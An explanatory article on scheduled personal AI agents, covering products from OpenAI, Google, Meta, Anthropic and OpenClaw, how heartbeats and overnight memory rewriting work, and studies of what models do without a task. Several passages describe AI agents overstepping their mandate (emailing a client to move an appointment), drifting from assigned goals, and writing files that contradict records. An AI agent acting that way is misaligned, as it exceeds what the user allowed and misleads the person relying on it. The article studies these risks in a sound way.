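# Personal AI agents that work on a schedule: self-directed tasks, drift and user reliance

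## What are scheduled personal agents?

A personal agent is an AI system that works for one person over weeks or months, with a memory, software tools and access to that person's accounts. A scheduled personal agent can also start work without a message from its user, whereas an ordinary chatbot only responds to messages. For example, it may read the inbox at 7 a.m. and send a briefing, or spend part of the night working on a subject the user never raised. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all released products of this kind between September 2025 and October 2026.

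The companies present the change as fixing a weakness of chat. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo wrote as OpenAI's head of applications that people who chat with an AI still have to spell out what they want and know what the system can do. Anthropic contrasts two of its own apps. The older one waits for the user to open a chat, while the newer one "comes to you" (quoted in Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*).

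### What the agent consists of

Carol, an invented user, tunes pianos in Columbus, Ohio, and wants an agent to help with her bookings and invoices. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write a fitting continuation of any text it receives. The model can only write, so it uses tools to do anything else. It writes a request in a set format, for example to search Carol's unread email, and ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as more text. The agent repeats this cycle until it finishes the job or reaches a limit.

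The most text a model can take in at once is its context window, and years of Carol's correspondence would not fit in it. The model also retains nothing from Monday's run when Tuesday's begins. The agent therefore needs a memory, which consists of notes about Carol and her past requests stored outside the model. At each run, the software copies some of these notes into the context window. It also adds the standing instructions, the stored text that tells the agent what to do each time it runs. Latitude is how much those instructions let the agent decide about the topic, method, timing and actions.

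Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes much the same thing in simpler terms. A task is what the user wants, a schedule is when it should happen, and a skill is a set of reusable instructions for how to do it. The agent has to fill in whatever the user leaves blank. Google's agent runs in the cloud, so the work would continue if Carol switched off her phone.

### Four kinds of unprompted work

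Carol's simplest request is for a reminder at noon on Friday to invoice Mr Hale. She has specified the wording and the time, so sending it doesn't require a language model. But companies group reminders with tasks that do require one. Tom's Guide's *Gemini just caught up to ChatGPT in one key way* illustrates a single Gemini feature with a reminder about a dentist's appointment, a weekday summary of calendar and email, and five ideas for blog posts every Sunday.

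A scheduled task with fixed content goes a step further. Carol asks for a daily 7 a.m. list of that day's appointments, with their addresses, and of unread messages from clients. She has chosen the time, the sources and the subject, but the agent still has to work out which messages come from clients and how to summarize a long complaint about a sticking key. Small changes of wording can leave the agent much more to decide. In Google's own example of a 7 a.m. task, the user asks Gemini to go through email, calendar and files and "let me know what to prioritize for the day". With that wording, Carol would also be asking the agent to rank her clients.

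With a monitor, Carol chooses the subject but not the timing. She asks to hear when a used Yamaha upright comes up for sale within fifty miles for under $3,000. The agent has to judge whether an advertisement counts, such as one for a piano at $3,050 or one with a cracked soundboard. Google separates monitors that run when an incoming email matches a filter from monitors that follow a topic such as news, sports or local events. Matching a filter is mechanical, but deciding whether a news item is the event the user had in mind takes interpretation. Google also warns that its monitors are not suited to fast-moving data or urgent jobs, such as catching tickets the moment they go on sale. A Google schedule does not run if the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks going. Because a monitor usually has nothing to report, Carol may not be able to tell a skipped check from a week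 without suitable pianos.

In a self-directed task, the agent chooses the subject as well. Carol might ask it to look into something each night that would help her, and to tell her about it in the morning. The agent could compare insurance policies for tradespeople or read about how dry winters affect soundboards. Some products choose tasks without any such instruction. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that, without being asked to track television prices, notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier. It looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

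These four steps describe how much control over timing and subject Carol gives the agent, but not which actions it may take. "Pay every supplier's invoice under $200 on Fridays" is a scheduled task with fixed content, yet it spends money, while an agent that freely chooses what to investigate may only be able to read and report. Carol therefore doesn't learn much from hearing that an agent is "autonomous" until she knows which of these freedoms it has.

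### The products, January 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI added Tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025, at first as a test version for paying subscribers. Subscribers chose what to request and when, and ChatGPT ran the request at that time and notified them. The feature, now called scheduled tasks, has since taken over briefings and monitoring from ChatGPT Pulse, a more ambitious product.

ChatGPT Pulse was an early consumer product built around self-directed work. It launched on 25 September 2025 for some paying customers, who received five to ten visual cards a day, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). ChatGPT did research once a night and chose the topics itself from stored memories, past chats, the user's ratings of earlier cards, current news and any connected apps. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, a user had asked about an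 urban garden and ChatGPT's memory included their love of tomatoes, so the morning's cards might recommend a variety to plant. At the launch, Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) doubted that everyone would want this and recalled Clippy, the animated paperclip that used to interrupt Microsoft Office users.

By June 2026 OpenAI was retiring Pulse and pointing users to scheduled tasks, explaining that proactive features work best when users can steer them. It recommended that former Pulse users schedule a request for daily suggestions they "might find useful or interesting", drawn from their past chats and emails. This request gives the agent nearly as much freedom to direct its own work as Pulse had, although the user now has to ask for the suggestions and set the time.

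OpenClaw came from outside the large companies. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it as an open-source program, and it spread quickly in early 2026. Users install it on their own computer, link it to a language model and talk to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Anyone can use it, though setting it up takes patience. A timer called the heartbeat wakes it at intervals without a request from the user, and the model then decides whether anything needs doing. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and said a foundation would look after the project.

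Google split the work between two products. The Daily Brief, which reached paying subscribers in the United States in mid-2026, arrives once each morning and draws on Gmail, Google Calendar and earlier chats. Google's *Daily Brief* describes a version in which the user cannot choose the hour. According to Google's help pages, a section called "Top of mind" lists timely items, mostly from mail and calendar, and another called "Looking ahead" suggests next steps towards longer-term goals. Carol's 10 a.m. appointment would belong in "Top of mind", and the model's own idea that she start teaching apprentices would belong in "Looking ahead".

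Gemini Spark is the agent proper. What it does without a fresh request depends on the schedules and monitors that the user has set up, of which Google allowed 50 at a time. Access widened fast:

- In May 2026 Google gave Spark to selected testers, and then to American subscribers to AI Ultra, its top plan, as Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) recounts.
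- On 24 July it added American subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan, and Ultra subscribers abroad, according to Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*.
- In October it merged Spark into the main Gemini chat, a redesign that Li (2026), in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, reported.
- On 17 November, now under the name Tasks in Gemini, the agent became free in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea, the six countries that Clubic's *L’agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste et prendre rendez-vous* lists.
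- By 3 December it was free in 190 countries and territories, but not in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria, according to Infobae's *Google amplía el acceso a su agente de IA Gemini Tasks* (2026).

The free US version can also call businesses and pay with Google Pay. Carol would have needed Google's most expensive plan to use the agent in June, but by Thanksgiving she could have used it for free.

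Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval. It also makes unrequested suggestions. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of a menu for a dinner party that the user had mentioned once, and users can reduce such messages or turn them off. Most people use Muse for free, though heavy users in the United States pay up to $100 a month, according to The Week's *Muse*. The app reached Britain in November, along with a voluntary monitoring scheme that Meta had agreed with the data protection regulator. Shortly before the British launch, Reuters reported complaints from Meta's own staff, including one about a message full of random bank balances, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail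 partners* (2026). Most of the faults apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September, for Pro and Business Premium subscribers. Pro then cost at least $100 a month. The Indian Express reported from the launch that a dot with no assigned work does "proactive research" through the user's connected apps, and that it can only read in that mode. On 19 November OpenAI began a small test on the $20 Plus plan (Engadget, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, 2026), and in December it opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, including in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The December release also added a view of what the agent is doing and watching. OpenAI gave Engadget no date for free accounts when asked (*OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

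Anthropic was late to offer a scheduled agent. It opened a waiting list for Claude Duet on 21 October 2026, for American subscribers to its Pro and Max plans (*Introducing Claude Duet*). Duet sends a short brief each morning, then checks the connected apps every few hours and writes only when something seems to need the user. It asks before it acts. Anthropic conceded that Duet can misjudge how urgent a matter is (NDTV Profit, *What Is Claude Duet?*). In November the company extended the preview to India and, according to People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India*, offered a public test version for Team plans there. Duet was still harder to get than the other large companies' agents.

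It is hard to say how many people use these agents. Muse has the most detailed public numbers, all of them estimates by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app markets. It had about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, then 10.2 million in the United States within 40 days. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that seven-day retention was 30%. If that rate held for everyone who installed the app, about three million people were still using it a week later. An estimated 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October went to promoting Muse. In late November, The Week gave 11 million downloads for the United States and Canada together, so either growth had slowed sharply or the magazine used an older count.

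For the others, only figures about access are available. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), and Google says hundreds of millions of users are newly eligible. These figures count people who could switch an agent on and do not show how many have done so, let alone how many let one choose its own work.

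### Three separate problems

Suppose Carol has had an agent for a year. It gives her a briefing at seven and has a standing instruction to look into something useful each night. One problem is what the agent pursues when the subject is open. If it writes essays on the history of the piano every night while her insurance lapses, it hasn't broken any instruction. She can only say that it chose badly, and she may not know what it passed over.

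Staying on task is a separate issue, because it applies only when the agent has been assigned a task. Carol asked for a briefing on appointments and client messages. If by spring it is mostly marketing ideas, and she never chose that change, the agent has undergone goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal. An agent can also overstep in a single action. If Carol wanted only a list of appointments and the agent writes to Mr Hale to move his, that is a scope violation, even if the new time suits everyone.

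The last problem is Carol's own behaviour. After three hundred accurate briefings she no longer opens her calendar, and one morning the briefing omits an appointment at a concert hall. Psychologists call this decline in checking automation complacency. It can develop even when an agent chooses its tasks well and never strays, because Carol stops checking once the agent has a good record. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for another, or make it worse. Requiring approval before each payment doesn't affect which subjects the agent picks at night, and tighter instructions that keep the briefing accurate for longer give Carol even less reason to open her calendar.

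## What happens when the agent wakes up without being asked?

The language model in Carol's agent runs only when ordinary software calls it, and it stops once it has written its answer. The agent seems to watch her inbox all day because the software calls the model repeatedly, each time with some text about Carol and about what earlier runs did.

### One run, step by step

Suppose Carol uses OpenClaw, whose code and instruction files anyone can read. Each run starts with a trigger, and the model has no part in this step. The trigger is usually a time, and a scheduler (a program that keeps a list of jobs) starts each job when it is due. An incoming email or the end of a background process can also start a run.

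The software then puts together the text that the model will read. It includes the prompt for that job, such as "list today's appointments with their addresses", and sometimes a short private note attached to the job, which OpenClaw calls its scratch. The software can also add a set of files, whose roles OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* sets out:

- AGENTS.md holds the standing instructions.
- SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and tone.
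- USER.md lists Carol's lasting preferences as commands, such as "Never book visits before nine". It shares a budget of 4,000 characters, so old commands have to make way for new ones.
- MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. The agent loads it only in private conversation with Carol, which keeps its contents out of group chats.
- The daily notes are a rough log of recent days.

With this text in its context window, the model uses its tools to read Carol's calendar and mail. It then takes an action, writes to her or stays silent. To stay silent, it has to write a fixed marker that means "no reply", and the software sends nothing.

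Finally, the run leaves a record. The scheduler saves an entry in the job's history, and the model can add a line to the daily notes. OpenClaw's developers write in the template that "mental notes do not survive a restart". If the model notes on Monday that Mr Hale asked about moving his appointment, it can mention this in Tuesday's briefing. But if it writes instead that he wants to cancel, it will treat that as a fact on Tuesday, and nothing in particular will prompt it to check his email.

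### Exact times and heartbeats

Carol's 7 a.m. briefing is an exact-time job. It has its own instruction, it starts at the minute she chose, and it should produce something every time. A heartbeat has a much vaguer purpose, and usually nothing needs attention. In October 2026, OpenClaw's *Automation* recommended exact-time jobs for reports and reminders, and the heartbeat for general monitoring.

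| | Exact-time job | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | At a set time, such as 7 a.m. | About every 30 minutes, if the agent is free |
| What it asks for | A particular piece of work | Anything that needs attention |
| What the model can see | A fresh context, or a chosen conversation | Normally the ongoing conversation with the user |
| Usual result | A report or a reminder | Silence |

The difference in context affects the results as much as the timing does. A briefing that starts fresh isn't influenced by what Carol was discussing last night, but it also can't draw on that discussion unless an earlier run left a note. A heartbeat in the main conversation can take into account that she said an hour ago she was running late. OpenAI's *Automations* makes the same distinction for Codex, the company's coding agent. A "heartbeat-style" job keeps returning to one conversation, while a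 standalone job starts from a new prompt each time.

By late November 2026, OpenClaw had retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. Setup now creates an ordinary job called "Proactive check", which by default still wakes the model every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. Carol can find the job in a list, edit it, delete it and look up its past runs. According to OpenClaw's older documentation, heartbeats never created task records, so it was harder for a user to tell a check that reported nothing from one that never ran. Unlike the old heartbeat, the new job doesn't suppress duplicate messages, so Carol may get the same update twice.

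OpenClaw's developers have restricted the agent in other ways too. The old default prompt was deliberately broad and included the line "Checkup sometimes on your human during day time", which OpenClaw quoted in earlier documentation. The sample prompt in the current documentation has instructions to read the model's scratch note and report only changes that need attention. In August 2026 the developers removed an experimental feature that picked out follow-ups from conversations and raised them at a later heartbeat. If Carol mentions that she ought to ring the concert hall next week and wants a reminder, she now has to ask for one.

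### What the instruction file asks for

The default AGENTS.md still leaves the agent a lot to decide. It lists four things to check in rotation, two to four times a day: urgent unread email, calendar events in the next 24 to 48 hours, mentions on social media, and the weather if the user might go out. The default interval produces 48 heartbeats a day, so a model that follows this list would do very little on most of them.

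The file lists four reasons to contact the user: an important email has arrived, an event is less than two hours away, the agent has found something interesting, or the agent has said nothing for more than eight hours. It also lists four reasons to stay quiet: it is between 23:00 and 8:00 and nothing is urgent, the user is clearly busy, nothing is new, or the last check was less than half an hour ago. If reasons of both kinds apply, the agent should stay quiet.

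Unlike the other reasons to write, the eight-hour rule depends on the agent's own silence, so it can apply even when the user has missed nothing. Quiet hours last nine hours, so an agent that sends nothing overnight has met the condition by 8:00 every morning. Read strictly, the rule can't produce a message by itself, because having nothing new to report is a reason to stay quiet, and reasons to stay quiet take priority. But it can make the agent more willing to write, so after eight hours of silence, trivial news that wouldn't have justified a message at noon may be enough.

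The file also lists work the agent can do without asking, such as organizing its memory files, updating documentation and revising what it has written about the user. The agent should ask before taking any public or outbound action the user did not request. The template directs the agent to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill when it learns a lesson, so the agent can edit the standing instructions its next run will read.

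### Carol's Tuesday

Carol has added her 7 a.m. briefing to the otherwise unchanged template. At 7:00 the briefing job starts in a fresh context. The model reads the calendar, the unread mail and Monday's notes, and sends her a list: Mr Hale at 10:00, a school in the afternoon, and an unanswered complaint from Mrs Ortega about a sticking key. It then adds a line to the daily notes about what the briefing covered. The template's quiet hours include 7:00, but the same file lets the agent do anything the user has asked for. The model should therefore send the briefing, but it has to work out for itself that Carol's request overrides the quiet hours.

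The agent sends nothing at the 7:30 and 8:00 heartbeats. At 8:30, Mr Hale's appointment is less than two hours away, which is a reason to message Carol, but she has already seen it in the briefing, so the agent stays quiet. The briefing ran in a separate context, so without the note about it, the model could easily send her a reminder she doesn't need.

At 10:40 the concert hall emails to ask whether Carol can tune its piano before five, for that evening's recital. The next heartbeat is at 11:00, so nobody reads the message for twenty minutes. It is clearly important, but the calendar shows that Carol is still with Mr Hale, and a busy user is a reason to stay quiet. The template makes an exception for urgent items only during quiet hours, so a literal reading would hold the email back until she has finished. The model follows the more sensible reading and writes to her at once. Carol phones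 the hall and moves her school visit.

Nothing else arrives that day except a newsletter from a piano technicians' guild. By the 19:30 heartbeat, the agent hasn't written to Carol for more than eight hours, and the newsletter counts as new. The model sends a short message about an article on soundboards and offers to draft a reply to Mrs Ortega. Without the newsletter, it should have stayed silent. At 3:00 on Wednesday morning, while Carol is asleep, another scheduled job will sort through the agent's notes.

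By midnight the scheduler has started 48 heartbeats and one briefing, and Carol has received three messages. Code set when each run began, but the model judged what was important, new or urgent, and whether she was busy. A different model, or the same one on another night, might have sent her one message or six.

### Twelve agents compared

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) compared OpenClaw with eleven other open-source projects to see how their developers had settled such questions. They looked for candidates through social media and eight searches of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, then chose the twelve from 93 eligible projects because they differed in useful ways. Four were assistants, including OpenClaw. Four were companions, which their developers present as a friend, partner or character. One was both, and three were components, such as a memory store,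 that plug into another agent. The other half of the paper is an interview study with people who built their own companions.

The researchers read each project's code, prompts and documentation along five dimensions:

- memory
- persona and identity
- when the agent makes contact, and what holds it back
- what it does in the background
- what it can do outside the conversation

Two researchers wrote the notes on nine of the projects. An AI coding agent drafted the notes on the other three, and the researchers checked those against the code. They didn't run any of the programs, so the study shows what developers configured, not how the agents behave in use. It also can't show how common each design is, because the researchers chose the projects for contrast. The study left out commercial agents such as Dots and Muse because outsiders can't read their code.

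The projects differ in ways that a user couldn't discover by chatting with them. One difference is whether code or the model makes the final decision to send a message. In Miru, a companion app, the model proposes a message, and the program checks whether the user has recently been active before delivering it. The assistant Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours. In GAIA, another assistant, a prompt instructs the model to end a mistakenly started background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. An unwanted message at 2 a.m. would therefore suggest a gap in the developer's checks if it came from Sentient, or a model that hadn't followed its prompt if it came from GAIA.

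OpenClaw has both kinds of limit. The quiet hours in AGENTS.md are written instructions, which the model may misapply. Each job also has an optional setting for active hours, and the scheduler doesn't start the job outside them. Carol could use that setting to stop her heartbeat from writing to her at night, but the heartbeat would then also miss a midnight email about a burst pipe at the concert hall.

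The systems also differ in what happens when the model's output doesn't make clear whether to send a message. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat wakes a companion after the user has been silent for a set time. Unless the model writes an explicit marker for "no action", the program normally sends whatever it wrote to the user's phone without review, even if the answer is confused or rambling. In Miru, the model has to propose a message before the program checks whether to send it, so an unclear answer would more likely result in no message. OpenClaw looks closer to dylan-heartbeat, because the model has to return the no-reply marker or record that nothing changed. Feng and colleagues found the instruction to use the marker but didn't test what OpenClaw delivers when the model leaves it out.

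The projects also differ in what they accept as a reason to message the user. The assistants generally require a message to be useful. GAIA acts on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, but not on plans the user only mentioned. The companions can write for the sake of the relationship. Miru's prompt describes a long silence as a possible sign of coldness and a reason to send a light greeting. The contrast isn't strict, because OpenClaw is an assistant but the eight-hour rule in its template would suit a companion just as well. The paper doesn't discuss that rule.

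Agents differ in whose account of the user they store. GAIA's prompts tell the model to use only the user's own statements as evidence about the user and to exclude anything the assistant said, so that its guesses don't get recorded as facts. Miru stores the model's impressions of the user, which the user never confirms, and some may be wrong. If Carol says she was tired after the concert hall job, the first approach would record that she was tired. The second might record that she finds concert work draining. Whether an agent is a companion doesn't determine which approach it takes. The companion N.E.K.O, for example, records the user's corrections and, in one of its modes, skips stretches of conversation in which the user took no part.

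The effect of saying no differs between agents. If the user declines a game in N.E.K.O, the code waits longer before the next invitation. In Leon, an assistant, a model classifies whether the reply was a refusal. If it was, the code suggests similar things less often, so a reply such as "maybe later" could lead to a lasting change or to none, depending on how the model classifies it. GAIA's prompt asks the model not to repeat an offer the user has declined, which works only if the model follows the instruction. Miru writes the user's response to its messages into a record of how the relationship is developing, and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user.

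Carol would find the same range within OpenClaw alone. If she tells the agent to stop writing in the evenings, under the template it should save this as a command in USER.md, which the model then has to follow every time. If she deletes the "Proactive check" job, the program won't create it again, even after a restart.

### An agent that revises its notes overnight

The 3:00 job in Carol's day is "dreaming", OpenClaw's name for background memory consolidation. The software goes through recent notes and conversations, selects what to keep, and rewrites the agent's long-term memory. Daily notes pile up quickly, so an agent that works for months needs something like this. The feature was still off by default in July 2026, according to an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, but it was on by default by late November.

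The current version of OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes three phases. The first gathers recent notes and removes duplicates, and the second looks for recurring themes. Only the third can change MEMORY.md, by scoring each candidate note and possibly adding it to the file. The basic score is based 30% on how well the note matched past memory searches, 24% on how often it came up, 15% on the variety of queries that found it, 15% on how recent it is, 10% on recurrence over several days and 6% on the density of its topic tags. Notes that featured in the earlier phases get a small boost. To be added, a note must also meet separate minimums for its score, its number of recalls and the number of different queries that found it.

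This formula favors whatever Carol talks about a lot, and it has no term for how serious the consequences of forgetting something would be. Suppose she mentions once in January that her insurance lapses on 30 June. If nothing brings that note up again, it will probably miss the minimums, and the nightly job will leave it out. The daily note will still exist, and the agent could have written the date into MEMORY.md when she mentioned it.

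When a candidate passes, a model compares it with the current file and decides whether to add it, merge it with an existing entry or replace an entry with it. The model returns only its decisions, and ordinary software in OpenClaw builds the new file from the source notes, so the model can't compose new claims about Carol. The software also excludes notes from untrusted sources and rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries. That limit applies to each rewrite separately, so seven rewrites in a row that each removed a quarter of the entries and added nothing would leave about 13% of the original entries.

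A replacement can still change how the agent treats Carol. Suppose MEMORY.md contains the entry "Carol wants concert work". Over several weeks she complains about her back and says more than once that she may give up concert halls. The nightly job promotes this remark, replacing the older entry. Her back recovers, but she doesn't think to mention it. When the concert hall writes again the next month, the heartbeat leaves the email for the morning because the agent's notes now suggest she isn't interested. Carol notices only that the agent has become slower to deal with concert halls.

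She could find out why, because OpenClaw saves the previous version of MEMORY.md before each rewrite, and a file called DREAMS.md records how many entries the job added, merged or replaced, with short extracts of the changes. But the job doesn't send her a message, so she would have to suspect a problem and go looking. Sentient runs a similar process when the user is idle, merging duplicate records, resolving contradictions and sometimes refreshing its general description of the user. Feng and colleagues point out that the user plays no part in these revisions and may notice that the agent's replies have changed without being told why.

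ChatGPT also revises its memory in the background. When OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024, the model wrote them during a chat, usually because the user had asked it to remember something, and they tended to go out of date. In April 2025 the company added a process that drew on past conversations without the user asking. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version in 2026, which went first to paying subscribers in the United States, with free users due to follow within weeks. The new version updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

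Updating a memory after a trip ends is useful, because users don't want restaurant tips for a city they left a month ago. The calendar is enough to justify that change, as long as the user really went. A change such as "Carol no longer wants concert work" is harder to justify because it depends on interpretation. OpenAI measures whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, and it reports improvements. Those tests measure the answers that memory produces, but not whether users notice a revision or agree with it.

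OpenAI gives users a page that summarizes what ChatGPT remembers, where they can correct details or say which topics ChatGPT should raise. Users who want more detail than the summary provides have to ask ChatGPT. Like DREAMS.md, the page helps only users who open it.

Correcting an error doesn't always erase it. In the projects that Feng and colleagues read, GAIA and a companion called pulse keep outdated facts alongside current ones. Leon hides a deleted record and permanently removes it only after a set period. Ombre Brain, a memory component for companions, lets memories fade over time unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, and moves the faded ones to an archive. It could keep using an angry remark about a client long after archiving the date of Carol's next insurance payment.

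## What do models do when they may choose their own task?

Carol's standing instruction to look into something useful each night leaves the subject open, but it still gives the agent a user and a purpose. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six leading models of the time a memory but no user, purpose or assignment, and recorded what they did.

### Eighteen runs without a task

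Each run lasted ten cycles. In each cycle the model could reason, use its tools and write a final answer, which the software gave back to it in the next cycle as a private note. Its tools only let it write to, search and delete from a memory, and message the operator, the person hosting the run. The operator answered briefly but usually didn't start a conversation. The system prompt, which the model read first, included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want."

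Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked through it with plans and versions. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven, it reflected on its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
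| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One of the o3 runs began with ant colonies. Ants find short routes by following each other's scent trails, and programmers have copied this method in search algorithms. By the fifth cycle the agent had proposed a "negative pheromone" that would push the search away from bad routes, and had written out the steps of the new algorithm. It then analyzed a toy network with two routes and wrote a Python program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it traced through the code and found four bugs, which it had not fixed when the run ended.

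The self-experiments were simpler. In one, a Gemini agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it opened its own notes instead. No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past its last cycle.

Szeider also had each model rate all 18 histories on a ten-point scale, from no inner experience to that of a mature human. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own histories a 1, while Sonnet 4 and Gemini averaged 8.3 for theirs. The Sonnet histories got 3.7 from GPT-5 and 9.3 from Grok. Models evidently differ a good deal in what they write about inner experience, so an agent's claim to find a topic fascinating does little to explain why it picked that topic.

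### How much eighteen runs can show

Three of the six models did the same kind of thing every time. Randomly shuffling the 18 labels among the models would produce three or more models this consistent only about 1% of the time, so what an agent did probably depended on its model.

But three runs of one model are less independent than they seem. Szeider kept the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings, a model tends to repeat itself when given the same prompt. Temperature alone can't explain how similar a model's runs are, though, because Grok 4 ran at 0 and still produced all three patterns. Szeider also doesn't report an independent check of the sorting, and the categories overlap. The Grok project, for example, simulated emotions but also included some philosophy.

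The wording of the prompt is a bigger worry. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the sentence "You exist in cycles", which suggests the model's own existence as a possible subject. Szeider used only one wording, and the tools gave the agent little else to examine. It had a memory and a correspondent but no files or user, so an agent looking for a subject would soon start examining itself.

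The operator may have steered the runs too. In the Gemini run, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and the agent chose emergence as its first topic. When a Claude Opus agent asked what would count as winning their exchange, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the run ended with thoughts on finitude. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 messaged the operator about eight times per run, and o3 less than once. So the models that wrote most about themselves were mostly the ones that received the most replies, and it's impossible to tell from 18 runs which caused which.

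Newer models have since replaced all six. They probably still differ from one another in what they do when they can choose their own task, but it is much less certain that Claude models still philosophize and OpenAI models still build things.

### Agents that read the files and stop

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) reports a far larger test, set instead in four invented public-service workplaces: a city budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college course catalog and the monitoring of local waterways. Each was a folder of records with unfinished work, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. Ten models, mostly small or older ones, worked in these folders for up to 50 turns under prompts such as "Do what you want." This gave 1,800 open-ended runs, plus 600 in which the agent had to write a summary.

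The agent read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs. In 80.3%, it then wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same material. Only 18.7% of runs produced a file or a self-chosen task. In 32.4% of runs, the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction.

Part of the apparent contradiction with the earlier result comes from the scoring. An agent that spent 50 turns thinking about its own nature would count as idle here but as reflecting for the full run in Vienna. The agents here also had no way to address a user, so one that would have asked Carol a sensible question counts as idle too. Claude Sonnet 4 is the most useful comparison because it took part in both experiments. In Vienna it made itself the subject in all three runs. Here, given a folder of municipal records, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped.

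Differences between models were again large. Google's Gemma-3-12B never produced anything in the open-ended runs, while Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, did so in 90% of them, though more than half of all Apertus runs ended with only boilerplate. When Kozachek and Srivastava reworded the prompts for two of the models, each model kept its general type of behavior, but the rates varied widely. In the college scenario, Qwen2.5-7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording, 0% with one paraphrase and 100% with another. A user who slightly rewords a standing instruction could easily cause a change that large by accident.

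One extra prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," is close to what Carol might write. It changed little for nine of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model that stood in for Sonnet 4, worked on at least one piece of unfinished business in 87% of its runs. In 35% it also left a file that contradicted the records. It ran through different software from the other nine, so the comparison is loose. Still, if newer models behave like this one, Carol has less reason to worry that her agent will do nothing and more reason to worry that it will get her figures wrong.

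### Agents that ask for instructions

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that were closer to Carol's. They ran OpenClaw around the clock for two weeks, with email, a chat server and their own storage. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the study is about what happened when twenty researchers tried to break the agents, but the description of the set-up includes a finding about initiative.

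The researchers very rarely saw OpenClaw agents pursue a goal without supervision, though they had expected to. The agents kept asking their operators for detailed instructions, including one called Ash, whose operator had told it to act autonomously. An OpenClaw agent can work unsupervised quite easily. If it needs an email account, for example, it can write the steps into the checklist it reads at each heartbeat, then do one step every half hour.

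Bugs probably account for some of the agents' passivity, but not all of it. Shapira and colleagues report that heartbeats and scheduled jobs frequently failed to start, and that some agents had no working scheduled jobs for the first few days. An upgrade on 10 February 2026 fixed part of this, but the researchers still didn't see agents organizing their own work afterwards unless a person explicitly told them how. Scheduling failures explain why an agent doesn't start, but not why one that is running and has permission to act asks what to do. There are no counts to show how much of the passivity the bugs caused, since this was an observation made along the way.

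Some of the rest may be due to agents following their default instructions. *OpenLife* (2026) describes another six agents built on OpenClaw, whose default text described the agent as a personal assistant that had "no independent goals" and stayed silent when idle. At first these agents did almost nothing except react to messages. After the researchers changed the set-up, self-initiated messages came to dominate.

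Developers can also program an agent's apparent initiative in advance. In a demonstration in *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent started work once its user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and it picked its tasks without any instruction for that night. It chose from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and a fixed policy ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. The developer had therefore supplied most of the options, although the choice would look free to the user.

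### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model in a much richer environment. Thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, were each given a separate copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Nobody gave them a task. Every hour the software cleared the conversation and reset the island, but each agent kept its memory files. Whenever an agent stopped, the software automatically sent a message asking it to continue.

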